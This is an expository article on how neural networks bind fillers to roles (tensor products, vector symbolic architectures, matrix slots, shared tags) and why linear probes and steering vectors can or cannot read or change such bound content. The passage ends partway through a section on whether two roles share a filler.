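# Limits of linear probing and steering for compositionally bound concepts

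## What is binding, and why does it matter for probes and steering vectors?

Binding is the pairing of an element, called a filler, with its place in a structure, called a role. Together they form a bound pair. To understand "cats chase dogs", a reader has to pair "cats" with the subject role and "dogs" with the object role. "Dogs chase cats" has the same fillers and roles but pairs them differently, so it expresses a different proposition, meaning the complete claim that a sentence makes.

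Language models store text as vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and much of the research on these vectors assumes that each is a sum of vectors for individual concepts. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) use "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" to show where this assumption fails. If we use the made-up vectors (1.0, 0.5) for "cats", (0.4, 1.2) for "chase" and (2.0, −0.3) for "dogs", both sentences add up to (3.4, 1.4), because addition ignores order. No later processing, however sophisticated, can tell the sentences apart from those two numbers. The same problem arises with 4 − 7 and 7 − 4, and with "the model deceives the user" and "the user deceives the model".

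Language models handle subtraction and word order well, so they cannot be relying on simply adding up word vectors. They must represent the pairing somewhere, but it is less clear what form it takes and whether simple tools such as linear probes and steering vectors can access it.

### Activations and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers, networks that pass a text through a stack of layers. The text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer the network computes a vector for every token. That vector is an activation. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe how the layers communicate. Each token has a running vector, the residual stream, which starts as the token's own embedding (a stored vector for that token). Every layer reads from this running vector and adds its result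 back in. As a formula, with $h_\ell$ for the stream after layer $\ell$:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{block}_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

The vector at the full stop in "dogs chase cats." initially contains no information about animals. Attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, then add information from the earlier words, and after some layers the vector can contain the content of the whole sentence. For this reason, Zhang and McCoy (2026) analyse language models at this token in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*.

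The residual stream is a sum of vectors by construction, but its content is not necessarily a sum of concepts, because the architecture doesn't determine what each added vector means. A layer may add a vector that stands for "dogs", for "dogs as the subject", or for nothing that has an English name.

### Reading with a probe, writing with a steering vector

A linear probe is a classifier that takes a weighted sum of an activation's entries to predict a property. For a yes-or-no property it computes

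$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $h$ is the activation, $w$ a list of weights, $b$ a constant, and $\sigma$ the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. For a property with many possible values, such as which noun is the subject, the probe has one row of weights per value, and the value with the highest score wins.

With the toy codes above, a probe for "dogs" could use $w = (1, 0)$ and $b = -2.5$. It assigns a probability of 0.25 to the fragment "cats chase", which has the code (1.4, 1.7). It assigns 0.71 to both "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats", so it detects the dogs in each sentence but doesn't distinguish who is chasing whom.

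Researchers leave the network frozen, run labelled text through it and fit the probe's weights to the stored activations, often by logistic regression. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) follows a typical recipe on Llama-3.1-8B. The positive examples for a concept are prompts that evoke it, and the negative examples are prompts on similar matters that leave it out. The probe is then tested at every layer on prompts that were not in its training set. This design suits detecting whether a concept is present, but such a training set never contrasts two texts that hold the same concepts in swapped roles, so nothing in the fitting trains the probe to separate them.

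A steering vector goes the other way: researchers add it to activations to change what the model does. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) sets out the most common construction, the difference of means. Collect one set of prompts A that shows the behaviour to suppress and another set B that shows the behaviour to bring out, record the activations $a_i$ and $b_j$ at one layer, and subtract the averages:

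$$v = \frac{1}{n_B}\sum_j b_j - \frac{1}{n_A}\sum_i a_i, \qquad x \leftarrow x + \alpha v$$

The second expression is the intervention itself, with $\alpha$ setting its strength. Researchers usually pick the layer by trying several on validation data.

With the toy codes, subtraction can steer from one noun to another. Suppose A contains "cats jump" and "cats sleep", and B contains "dogs jump" and "dogs sleep". Subtracting A's average code from B's cancels the verbs and leaves (1.0, −0.8), the code for "dogs" minus the code for "cats". Adding this to "cats chase" gives exactly the code for "dogs chase". The same method cannot steer from "cats chase dogs" to "dogs chase cats", because the two averages are equal and the steering vector is zero.

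*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) lists the main methods for making steering vectors. Activation Addition uses a single pair of contrasting prompts, and Contrastive Activation Addition averages over many pairs. Inference-Time Intervention fits a probe to each attention head to separate true answers from false ones, keeps the heads whose probes predict best, and shifts their activations along the difference of means. Using probe accuracy to choose where to steer presupposes that the places where information is easy to read are also good places to change it.

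### One hypothesis, two versions

The assumption behind both tools is the linear representation hypothesis, the view that an activation is approximately a sum of concept directions. A concept direction is a direction in activation space taken to stand for one concept. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, write it with weights:

$$x = \sum_i a_i v_i, \qquad a_i \approx \langle x, v_i \rangle$$

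Each $v_i$ is the direction for one feature, and $a_i$ is how strongly that feature is present. A probe multiplies $x$ with $v_i$ entry by entry and sums the results (the inner product, in angle brackets). This recovers $a_i$ if the directions are nearly perpendicular and only a few features are active at once. Steering raises $a_i$ by adding a multiple of $v_i$ to $x$.

The linear representation hypothesis is widely studied but ambiguous. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 447 new papers using the phrase in 2025. They distinguish a strong form, in which networks represent all features as directions, from a weak form, in which they represent some features that way. Several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which is a counterexample to the strong form. The weak form is hard to refute because it fits almost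 any finding. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is "not one hypothesis but a family".

For binding, a different split matters more, and it concerns what counts as a concept. Under the per-concept version, each concept has one direction wherever it occurs:

$$h(\text{cats chase dogs}) = e(\text{cats}) + e(\text{chase}) + e(\text{dogs})$$

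Under the per-pair version, each bound pair has its own direction:

$$h(\text{cats chase dogs}) = e(\text{cats-as-subject}) + e(\text{chase-as-verb}) + e(\text{dogs-as-object})$$

Unlike the per-concept version, the per-pair version gives the two sentences different codes. Each code is still a sum of directions, so a defender of linearity can use the per-pair version to answer objections about word order.

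Zhang and McCoy object that treating every pair as an independent unit multiplies the number of concepts and loses the relations between them. "Cats-as-subject" would be no more related to "cats-as-object" than to "Tuesday-as-object", and a network that had learned something about cats as subjects would have to learn it again for cats as objects. McCoy and colleagues also doubt the idea because of the number of concepts it requires, and they report experiments in which language models appear to combine fillers and roles systematically.

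The number of features needed depends on how many roles there are. Fifty thousand words in ten roles make half a million pairs, which is a lot but perhaps not absurd. But these pairs can be ambiguous when a text makes two claims at once, a case the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn worked through in 1988. Suppose a system represents "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" as a set of features: John-agent, loves, Mary-patient, Bill-agent, hates, Sally-patient. "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" yields the same set. To tell them apart, the system needs finer features, such as "agent of a loving of Mary", and the number of features then approaches the number of sentences.

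There is a way to keep a direction for each pair without making the pairs independent. Wattenberg and Viégas describe a simple scheme for an ordered pair $(x, y)$:

$$r = Ax + By$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are fixed matrices, one for each position. If $v$ is the direction for "cats", then "cats in first position" has the direction $Av$ and "cats in second position" has $Bv$. For random orthogonal matrices these are nearly perpendicular, so an inner product with $Av$ picks out cats in first position only. Tensor product encoding, which multiplies a filler vector by a role vector, works similarly. The per-pair version correctly describes the geometry of both schemes, but the pairs are not independent, because a small set of parts generates all the directions.

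Much of the disagreement about whether networks represent things linearly comes from conflating these positions. A successful probe for "dogs is the subject" supports the per-pair version, but it isn't evidence that "dogs" has a single direction of its own. Under the matrix scheme, "dogs" has no such direction, so a probe for dogs in any position has to combine $Av$ and $Bv$.

### The binding problem before language models

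The difficulty first came up in models of perception, long before transformers. Von der Malsburg, in *Binding in Models of Perception and Brain Function*, credits the classic illustration to Frank Rosenblatt, an early builder of neural networks. In it, a visual system has four neurons, which respond to triangles, squares, anything in the upper half of the visual field and anything in the lower half. A fifth neuron is meant to detect a square in the upper half, and fires when the "square" and "upper" neurons are both active. When the system sees a triangle above a square, all four neurons fire, so the detector fires too, even though the square is in the lower half. Von der Malsburg calls this merging of several objects' features into a single set the superposition catastrophe. People make similar mistakes when they see a display too briefly.

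Neuroscientists have proposed several solutions to the binding problem, which Velik (2012) reviews in *From Simple Receptors to Complex Multimodal Percepts*. One is combination coding, with a dedicated cell for each combination of features, such as a yellow triangle at the top. Another is synchrony, in which neurons that represent the same object fire in time with each other. A third is attention that handles one object at a time. Combination coding is the biological counterpart of the per-pair version, and it faces the same objection, that there are more combinations than cells. Here too, the objection has been disputed. Velik cites calculations by Ghose and Maunsell suggesting that the visual cortex has enough neurons for every visual percept a person could tell apart. Some vision scientists now deny that there is a visual binding problem. *Suggestions that there is no visual binding problem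 ignore evidence* replies with cases in which people see colours and movements in the wrong combinations.

Fodor and Pylyshyn moved the argument from perception to thought, criticizing connectionism, the programme of explaining the mind by neural networks. They observed that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, and they called this property systematicity. We would expect it if both thoughts consist of the same parts in different arrangements. They argued that a network whose units only excite and inhibit each other has no such parts, so systematicity would be an accident. They accepted that a network could implement a symbol system, but in their view the explanation would then lie in the symbols. Their article drew many replies, and Wattenberg and Viégas note that a common kind proposed a mechanism by which vectors could preserve relationships.

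Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, restated the problem for machine learning. They wrote that artificial networks cannot flexibly combine information that is spread across them. This is a limitation of the networks themselves, whereas in neuroscience the binding problem is a gap in understanding. They divided the problem into forming separate entities from raw input, keeping those entities apart in the representation, and using them to build new inferences. They illustrated the second part with a scene containing a red apple and a green pear. A representation that encodes colours and shapes separately cannot distinguish this scene from one with a green apple and a red pear.

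Greff and colleagues took poor generalisation as their evidence that networks do not bind. That argument is much weaker now that language models write working software and prove theorems, which a system could not do if it confused the arguments of a function or the two sides of an implication. The distinction between a code that keeps pairings and one that loses them is still valid, though, and it matters to anyone who reads or edits a network's vectors from outside.

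### What has to be settled

A probe can recover role information from a vector only if the vector contains it. A plain sum of word vectors does not contain role information, so no probe of any kind could recover it from the sum. The information may also be in the vectors of other tokens.

When one linear probe fails to read information from a network, that is weak evidence that no linear tool can. Lee and colleagues describe a small transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes that classified the pieces as black or white reached only 62 to 75% accuracy. When the probes instead classified pieces as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99%. The network did represent the board, but it encoded each piece relative to the player about to move, so a piece's label switched every turn.

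Even if a linear probe can read bound content, a steering vector may not be able to change it. A theoretical result from Park and colleagues links probe directions to steering directions, but Lee and colleagues point out that it covers only the last layer, and most steering happens in earlier layers. Wattenberg and Viégas give a reason to expect the two directions to differ when content is bound. If a network stores a concept along one direction for the current word and along another for the previous word, a probe may do well using either copy, while the network's next output depends on the two in quite different proportions.

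## How can a vector store which filler goes with which role?

Adding role vectors to the word vectors does not solve the binding problem. If "cat chases dog" becomes cat + subject + dog + object, then "dog chases cat" has the same sum, because it adds the same four vectors in a different order. Hiratani and Sompolinsky (2022) point out in *Optimal quadratic binding for relational reasoning in vector symbolic neural architectures* that addition works for a single pair, because subtracting the role leaves the filler. But it scales badly to several pairs. The remedy is to combine each filler with its role using an operation other than plain addition, then add the results.

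### Tensor product representations

*Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) uses multiplication to bind each filler to its role. Smolensky's work began as a reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn's criticism of connectionism.

Building a tensor product representation (TPR) starts with splitting the structure into pairs of fillers and roles. For "cat chases dog" these are cat as subject and dog as object (we can leave out the verb, which is the same in both sentences). Every filler and every role gets its own vector. The tensor product $f \otimes r$ then multiplies each entry of the filler vector with each entry of the role vector, which gives a matrix with one row per filler entry and one column per role entry. Finally, we add the matrices of all the pairs:

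$$h = \sum_i f_i \otimes r_i$$

Take the simplest possible codes: $f_{cat} = (1,0)$, $f_{dog} = (0,1)$, $r_{subject} = (1,0)$ and $r_{object} = (0,1)$. "Cat chases dog" gives the identity matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

"Dog chases cat" gives its mirror image:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

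The rows stand for cat and dog, and the columns for subject and object. The two matrices have the same row sums, because each animal appears once, and the same column sums, because each role has one filler. Only the positions of the ones show which animal fills which role.

Many early networks used codes like these without calling them tensor products. Smolensky's example is NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English text. It had a separate pool of input units for each of seven letter positions, with one unit per letter in every pool. If the roles keep one-hot codes but the fillers are arbitrary vectors, a TPR concatenates the fillers, with each copied into its own block of entries. In the general case, roles and fillers are both arbitrary vectors, so every entry of $h$ can contribute to every pair, and no entry has a meaning of its own.

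The inner product of two bound pairs splits into two factors:

$$(f \otimes r)\cdot(f' \otimes r') = (f \cdot f')(r \cdot r')$$

If the vectors for "cat" and "dog" are similar, then "cat as subject" is similar to "dog as subject". This answers part of the complaint against giving every pair its own direction, since the directions here preserve the relations between the words. But if the two role vectors are perpendicular, "cat as subject" has no similarity to "cat as object". If all roles instead share one vector, the sum becomes $(\sum_i f_i) \otimes r$, which again represents only an unordered collection of words.

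### Unbinding

Unbinding recovers the filler of a given role. For role $j$ we need a vector $u_j$ whose inner product is 1 with $r_j$ and 0 with every other role vector in the structure. Multiplying the matrix by $u_j$ then removes all the other pairs:

$$h\,u_j = \sum_i f_i\,(r_i \cdot u_j) = f_j$$

Smolensky proved that such vectors exist whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others. In the toy code the role vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, so each one is its own unbinding vector. Multiplying the identity matrix by (1, 0) returns (1, 0), the cat, and multiplying the mirror image by the same vector returns (0, 1), the dog.

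Independent roles need not be perpendicular. Suppose we change $r_{object}$ to (0.6, 0.8), which partly overlaps with $r_{subject}$. The matrix for "cat chases dog" becomes

$$h = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.6&0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying it by $r_{subject}$ now gives (1, 0.6), which is the cat vector plus 0.6 times the dog vector. Smolensky calls this leak the intrusion of one role into another. Its size is the cosine of the angle between the two role vectors, multiplied by the ratio of their lengths. Multiplying by the proper unbinding vector for the subject, (1, −0.75), gives exactly (1, 0), the cat vector.

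A space of $N$ dimensions has at most $N$ linearly independent role vectors. With more roles, unbinding is no longer exact, but the error grows gradually. Smolensky showed that for random role vectors of length 1, the typical intrusion shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so a large space can hold many more roles than dimensions if some noise is acceptable.

The same procedure in reverse finds the role of a given filler. This is less reliable because a filler can have several roles, while a role usually has one filler. For "dog chases dog", unbinding with the dog vector returns the sum of the subject and object role vectors.

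### Which roles to use

Exact unbinding does not help if the roles are too coarse. Suppose we add the codes for two letter pairs, ab and cd, using the roles "first" and "second". The sum contains a and c as first letters, and b and d as second letters. Adding the codes for ad and cb gives the same sum, so the pairing is lost, as it was with the two love-and-hate sentences about John, Mary, Bill and Sally.

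Smolensky avoids this by choosing more specific roles. If a has the role "followed by b" and c has the role "followed by d", the two sums differ. But roles based on neighbours can also fail to distinguish strings. If each letter's role consists of the letters directly before and after it, the strings aaa and aaaa contain the same set of filler-role pairs.

With the roles "first" and "second", the strings ax, ay, bx and by can all have different codes, but those codes cannot be linearly independent. Whatever vectors stand for the filler-role pairs, the code for ax plus the code for by equals the code for ay plus the code for bx, because both sums contain the same four pairs.

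### Nested structure and its cost

A filler can itself be a structure. In "Ann thinks the cat chases the dog", the object of "thinks" is a whole clause. Let $C$ be the matrix for that clause. The full sentence is then

$$f_{Ann} \otimes r_{subject} + C \otimes r_{object}$$

and expanding $C$ produces terms such as $f_{cat} \otimes r_{subject} \otimes r_{object}$, for the cat as subject of the object clause. To find out who is chasing, we unbind the object role first and then the subject role. The order of the roles matters, so the subject of the object clause stays distinct from the object of a subject clause.

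Each level of nesting multiplies the number of entries in the code by the number of role dimensions. With 1,000-dimensional fillers and ten role dimensions, a flat sentence needs 10,000 numbers, a clause inside it needs 100,000, and a clause inside that needs a million. The terms for different depths are arrays of different sizes, so they can't be added entry by entry. *Vector symbolic architectures for context-free grammars* (2020) places them side by side, and notes that unlimited nesting would require an infinite-dimensional space. According to *Holographic Reduced Representations* (Plate, 1995), Smolensky proposed a hard limit on depth, for instance four levels. A transformer's residual stream has the same width for every token and every sentence, so it has no room for a code that grows with depth.

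### Keeping the size fixed

Vector symbolic architectures (VSAs) keep the bound pair the same size as its parts. *Vector Symbolic Architectures answer Jackendoff's challenges for cognitive neuroscience* describes them all as descendants of the tensor product that use some function to reduce the $D^2$ entries of the matrix $f \otimes r$ to $D$ numbers. *Hey Pentti, We Did It!* (2025) gives a modern definition with two core requirements. The product of two vectors must belong to the same space as the vectors, and an approximate inverse must take the product and one of the vectors and return something correlated with the other.

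Plate's version is circular convolution. It adds up the entries of the tensor product along its diagonals, wrapping around at the edges:

$$(r \circledast f)_j = \sum_{k=0}^{D-1} r_k\, f_{(j-k) \bmod D}$$

We unbind by convolving the result with a rearranged copy of the role vector, in which entry $j$ moves to position $-j$ (again wrapping around). Convolving a random role vector with this copy gives a vector with a value near 1 in the first position and small random values elsewhere. Convolving anything with such a vector leaves it almost unchanged, so we recover the filler with some noise.

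Compression can give different sentences the same vector. In the toy code, convolution turns "cat chases dog" into (2, 0) and "dog chases cat" into (0, 2), which are distinct, but "cat chases cat" and "dog chases dog" both become (1, 1). Two numbers are too few to distinguish all four sentences when they are built this way. Plate therefore used long vectors with random entries, which make such collisions very unlikely. He also added a clean-up memory, a list of all known vectors from which the system picks the one closest to the noisy result.

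Plate tested the scheme with 512-dimensional vectors. For "Mark ate the fish", unbinding the agent gave a vector whose inner product was 0.62 with Mark, 0.47 with John and 0.41 with Paul. John and Paul scored so high because he had built the vectors for people from shared features. Nesting reduced the margin. In "Hunger caused Mark to eat the fish", unbinding the eater in a single step gave 0.27 for Mark and 0.23 for Paul. A safer method was to recover the inner sentence first, replace it with its clean version from memory, and then unbind the agent.

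Plate also compared vectors for whole sentences. "John saw the fish" had an inner product of 0.71 with "John saw Mark", but only 0.33 with "The fish saw John". The verb alone accounted for about 0.33, so swapping the roles removed all the similarity that came from John and the fish.

Gayler's simpler scheme uses vectors of +1s and −1s and binds a filler to a role by multiplying their vectors entry by entry. This keeps only the main diagonal of their tensor product. Multiplying by the role vector again undoes the binding, because each of its entries squares to 1.

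Kanerva's binary codes bind with exclusive or (XOR), which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree. If we write +1 for 0 and −1 for 1, XOR becomes multiplication, so the binding step is the same as Gayler's. To combine several pairs, Kanerva's scheme takes a majority vote at each position, which keeps the result binary.

These operations ignore the order of their inputs, so the subject of an object clause gets the same code as the object of a subject clause. Plate suggested using separate role vectors for each verb, or shuffling the entries of one input before binding. Wattenberg and Viégas describe a binary version of the shuffle, $x \oplus P(y)$, where $P$ is a fixed reordering of the bits.

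### A bound vector does not resemble its filler

*Should Semantic Vector Composition be Explicit?* (2021) describes a bound vector as typically unlike either of its inputs. With ±1 vectors the reason takes one line. The cosine between a filler $f$ and its bound version is

$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} f_i\,(f_i r_i) = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} r_i$$

because $f_i^2 = 1$. The filler drops out, and what remains is the average of $D$ random signs. Its mean is zero and its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{D}$, or about 0.03 for 1,000 dimensions. "Dog as object" is thus no closer to "dog" than a random vector would be. The plain sum of "dog" and "object", by contrast, would have a cosine of about 0.71 with "dog".

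Binding preserves the similarities among fillers in the same role. Multiplying "dog" and "wolf" by the same role vector leaves their inner product unchanged, because every role entry squares to 1. In effect, each role moves the whole vocabulary to a new part of the space and keeps its internal layout intact. Plate suggests adding the unbound fillers to the sum if the sentence vector should also resemble its words. A vector could therefore contain both a plain "dog" direction and a bound one.

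### How many pairs fit?

Because all the pairs share the same $D$ numbers, unbinding one of them picks up noise from the others, known as crosstalk. For random ±1 vectors we can work out how much. Let $\odot$ stand for multiplication entry by entry, and let $h$ hold $n$ pairs:

$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i \odot f_i$$

Multiplying by the first role vector gives

$$r_1 \odot h = f_1 + \sum_{i=2}^{n} r_1 \odot r_i \odot f_i$$

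The first term is the filler we want. Each of the other $n-1$ terms behaves like a random ±1 vector. To identify the filler, we take the inner product of this noisy vector with every filler in the vocabulary and choose the one with the highest score.

The correct filler scores exactly $D$ against its own copy. Its inner product with each crosstalk term is a sum of $D$ random signs, with mean 0 and variance $D$. The correct score therefore has mean $D$ and variance $(n-1)D$. A given wrong filler has only random matches, one with $f_1$ and $n-1$ with the crosstalk, so its score has mean 0 and variance $nD$. The two scores are uncorrelated, which means that the variance of their difference is $(n-1)D + nD = (2n-1)D$. Measured in standard deviations, the lead of the correct filler is

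$$\frac{D}{\sqrt{(2n-1)D}} = \sqrt{\frac{D}{2n-1}}$$

With 1,000 dimensions and 10 role-filler pairs, the correct filler's lead over a wrong one is about 7.3 standard deviations. In a vocabulary of 1,000 fillers, the chance that any of the 999 wrong ones scores higher than the correct one is less than one in a billion.

With 50 pairs, the lead falls to about 3.2 standard deviations. A given wrong filler now outscores the correct one about once in 1,350 readings. Because there are 999 wrong fillers, an average of 0.74 of them outscore the correct one per reading. These cases cluster in readings where crosstalk lowers the correct filler's score, so the correct filler still comes first about 88% of the time. Reading out all 50 roles would produce about six errors. About 2,250 dimensions would bring the error rate below one in a thousand.

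The number of dimensions needed grows in proportion to the number of pairs, but only with the logarithm of the vocabulary size. Plate found the same pattern for circular convolution. He also warned that similar vectors cause more errors. Related concepts in a language model would have similar vectors, so the figures for random vectors are optimistic in that respect.

A better operation helps only when there are few pairs. Hiratani and Sompolinsky searched numerically for the best scheme whose outputs are weighted sums of products $f_i r_j$. For a single pair, with the output no larger than the inputs, the best scheme they found loses 20% of the filler's variance, while circular convolution loses 50%. But when there are many pairs and the output is much smaller than the full tensor product, no scheme of this kind does much better than one with random weights. Crosstalk therefore comes mostly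 from compression rather than from the particular scheme.

### Matrix slots and shared tags

A network can also bind without multiplying two variable vectors together. In the matrix scheme $Ax + By$, the roles are fixed matrices, which Wattenberg and Viégas compare to slots for storing data. If $A$ and $B$ are orthogonal, multiplying by the transpose of $A$ reads out the first slot:

$$A^\top(Ax + By) = x + A^\top B y$$

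The second term is crosstalk again. It is zero if the two matrices write to perpendicular parts of the space, but then each slot has fewer dimensions.

This scheme resembles what transformers do, since each attention head multiplies the vectors it attends to by fixed weights and adds the result to the residual stream. Wattenberg and Viégas caution that the match is inexact, because a single head writes to only a small part of the space and the matrices of different heads aren't guaranteed to be nearly orthogonal. Matrices can also encode nested structure in a vector of fixed size. If a parent node has the code $M_1 c_1 + M_2 c_2$, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the codes of its children, the same rule can apply at every level. The code preserves the order of nested roles because $M_1 M_2$ generally differs from $M_2 M_1$.

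A network can store the pairing across several tokens by giving the tokens that belong together a shared tag. For a red apple and a green pear, it could add one tag vector to the tokens "red" and "apple", and another to "green" and "pear". To find the colour of the apple, it would look for the colour token whose tag matches the one on "apple". The tags can be arbitrary as long as they differ, so a tag on its own may mean nothing. The pairing is lost if we add up the four token vectors, because a green apple and a red pear would give the same total. Feng and Steinhardt found tags of this kind, called binding IDs, in language models.

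### One family of schemes

McCoy and colleagues note that all major VSAs are special cases of a linearly transformed TPR:

$$h = W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

Here $W$ is a fixed matrix applied to the entries of the tensor product, listed as one long vector, and $b$ is a constant vector. Such a $W$ exists because every entry of a bound vector in these schemes is a weighted sum of products $f_i r_j$, and the tensor product contains all of those products. For Gayler's multiplication, $W$ selects the main diagonal, and for circular convolution it sums the wrap-around diagonals. Kanerva's binding also fits once we rewrite the bits as signs, although the majority vote is an extra, nonlinear step.

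Matrix slots fit too. If the roles have the codes (1, 0) and (0, 1), the tensor product is simply $x$ and $y$ side by side, and a $W$ made of the blocks $A$ and $B$ turns it into $Ax + By$. Conversely, once we fix the role, each of these binding operations amounts to multiplying the filler by a matrix that depends only on that role:

$$h = \sum_i M_{r_i} f_i + b$$

In Gayler's scheme, $M_r$ has the role vector on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In Plate's scheme, each row of $M_r$ is the row above it shifted by one place. So every bound pair has its own direction, $M_r f$, as in the matrix scheme.

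Because the family is so broad, a good fit between a linearly transformed TPR and a trained network does not show which scheme the network uses, as McCoy and colleagues acknowledge. The schemes still differ in practice because $W$ may discard information that the full tensor product keeps. The table compares them for vectors of $D$ dimensions.

| Scheme | How it combines filler and role | Size | How to recover a filler | Main weakness |
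|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | Adds them | $D$ | Subtract the role (single pair only) | Loses the pairing with two or more pairs |
| Tensor product | Multiplies every entry with every entry | $D^2$, more with nesting | Multiply by an unbinding vector; exact for independent roles | Size |
| Circular convolution (Plate) | Sums the wrap-around diagonals of the tensor product | $D$ | Convolve with the rearranged role, then clean up | Crosstalk; ignores the order of nested roles |
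| Elementwise multiplication (Gayler) | Multiplies matching entries | $D$ | Multiply by the role again, then clean up | Crosstalk; ignores the order of nested roles unless entries are shuffled |
| Binary codes (Kanerva) | XOR, then a majority vote over pairs | $D$ bits | XOR with the role again, then clean up | Crosstalk; ignores the order of nested roles unless bits are shuffled |
| Matrix slots | Multiplies the filler by the role's matrix | $D$ | Multiply by the transposed matrix | Crosstalk wherever slots overlap |
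| Shared tags | Adds the same tag to each token that belongs together | $D$ per token | Find the token with the matching tag | No single token contains the pairing |

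## What can a linear probe read from bound content, and what can it not?

A linear probe can recover the filler bound to a role if the researcher has chosen the role in advance. Binding multiplies the filler with the role, and unbinding multiplies the resulting code by an unbinding vector, which is constant for a known role. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) argue for testing nonlinear probes because reading a role back from a tensor product requires multiplying entries of the activation with each other, which a linear probe can't do. But a probe for a known role doesn't need to do this, and linear probes in the same study recovered roles from full activations with about 98% accuracy.

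In the toy code from the last section, "cat chases dog" is the identity matrix, and "dog chases cat" is the same matrix with its columns swapped. A probe for "dog is the subject" puts a weight of 1 on the entry in the second row and first column, and 0 on the other three. It returns 0 for the first sentence and 1 for the second. If the role vectors overlap, the probe is still linear, but its weights on the second row are the entries of the subject's unbinding vector.

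Zhang and McCoy derive the weights for the general case, in which the activation $h$ is a linearly transformed tensor product with matrix $W$ and constant $b$. To predict which filler has role $j$, the probe computes one score per filler, $W_{\text{probe}}h + b_{\text{probe}}$, with

$$W_{\text{probe}} = F\,(u_j^\top \otimes I)\,W^{+}, \qquad b_{\text{probe}} = -W_{\text{probe}}\,b$$

The bias subtracts the constant $b$. The matrix $W^{+}$, a pseudoinverse of $W$, then estimates the original tensor product. The middle factor, in which $I$ is the identity matrix, unbinds role $j$ using its unbinding vector $u_j$. $F$, whose rows are the filler vectors, takes the inner product of each with the result. Every step is linear, so they combine into a single matrix. The probes for subject and object differ only in $u_j$.

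The pseudoinverse is the weakest step in deriving the probe. In one set-up, the tensor product had 4,096 entries and the network's hidden state only 256, so no exact inverse existed. A regularized pseudoinverse still worked, perhaps because the codes that occur fill only a small part of the larger space. On EmbeddingGemma, a model that turns sentences into vectors, the derived probe picked the right subject out of 77 occupations in every test sentence, and an ordinary trained probe did so in 99.8% of them. On ModernBERT, the derived probe's accuracy was 89.6% and the trained probe's was 99.3%.

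### One score per pair

The real limit on linear probes comes from the sum over pairs. Let $B(f, r)$ be the vector that a network uses for filler $f$ in role $r$, whatever the binding scheme. The activation is $h = \sum_i B(f_i, r_i) + b$, and a linear readout with weights $w$ and constant $c$ gives

$$w \cdot h + c = \sum_i w \cdot B(f_i, r_i) + w \cdot b + c = \sum_i s(f_i, r_i) + c'$$

where $s(f, r) = w \cdot B(f, r)$ and $c' = w \cdot b + c$. So any linear readout of a sum of bound pairs is itself a sum of one score per pair. "Dog as subject" adds the same amount to the total whether the object is a cat, a dog or a postman.

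The proof holds for any $B$, including tensor products, circular convolution, elementwise multiplication and matrix slots. It does not cover Kanerva's binary codes, because they use a majority vote instead of a sum.

The converse holds if the vectors of the bound pairs are linearly independent: for any table of scores, some $w$ produces it. A linear probe can then read a property if and only if we can score each pair so that the total is above a threshold when the property holds and below it otherwise. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, call such readouts component-wise additive. They use the simplest kind of code, in which each position has its own block of entries, with a single 1 and the rest 0.

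This gives a quick way to prove that a linear probe must fail. Take equal numbers of sentences that the probe should label "yes" and "no". If both groups contain the same pairs overall, their codes have the same sum, so their scores have the same total. But if a probe separated the groups, every "yes" score would be above the threshold and every "no" score below it, so the totals would differ.

### What a sum of scores can detect

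A linear probe can read the filler of a fixed role by scoring the pairs that involve that role and giving 0 to all others. In a single clause, it can also detect a whole proposition, including who does what to whom. For example, a probe for "the model deceives the user" could give one point each to "model as agent", "deceives as verb" and "user as patient", with a threshold of 2.5. That sentence scores 3, "the model helps the user" scores 2, and "the user deceives the model" scores 1, because only the verb matches.

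Conditions with more pairs are harder to read reliably, because each pair adds its own reading error while the nearest wrong sentence is always one point away. If the errors are independent and of similar size, the total error grows with the square root of the number of pairs.

### Whether two roles have the same filler

Suppose we want a probe to answer "same" for "cat chases cat" and "dog chases dog", and "different" for "cat chases dog" and "dog chases cat". In the toy code, the two "same" sentences add up to

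$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

and so do the two "different" ones:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

If we write 0 for cat and 1 for dog, "different" is the exclusive or (XOR) of the subject and the object, so no linear probe can separate the cases where the two differ from the cases where they match.

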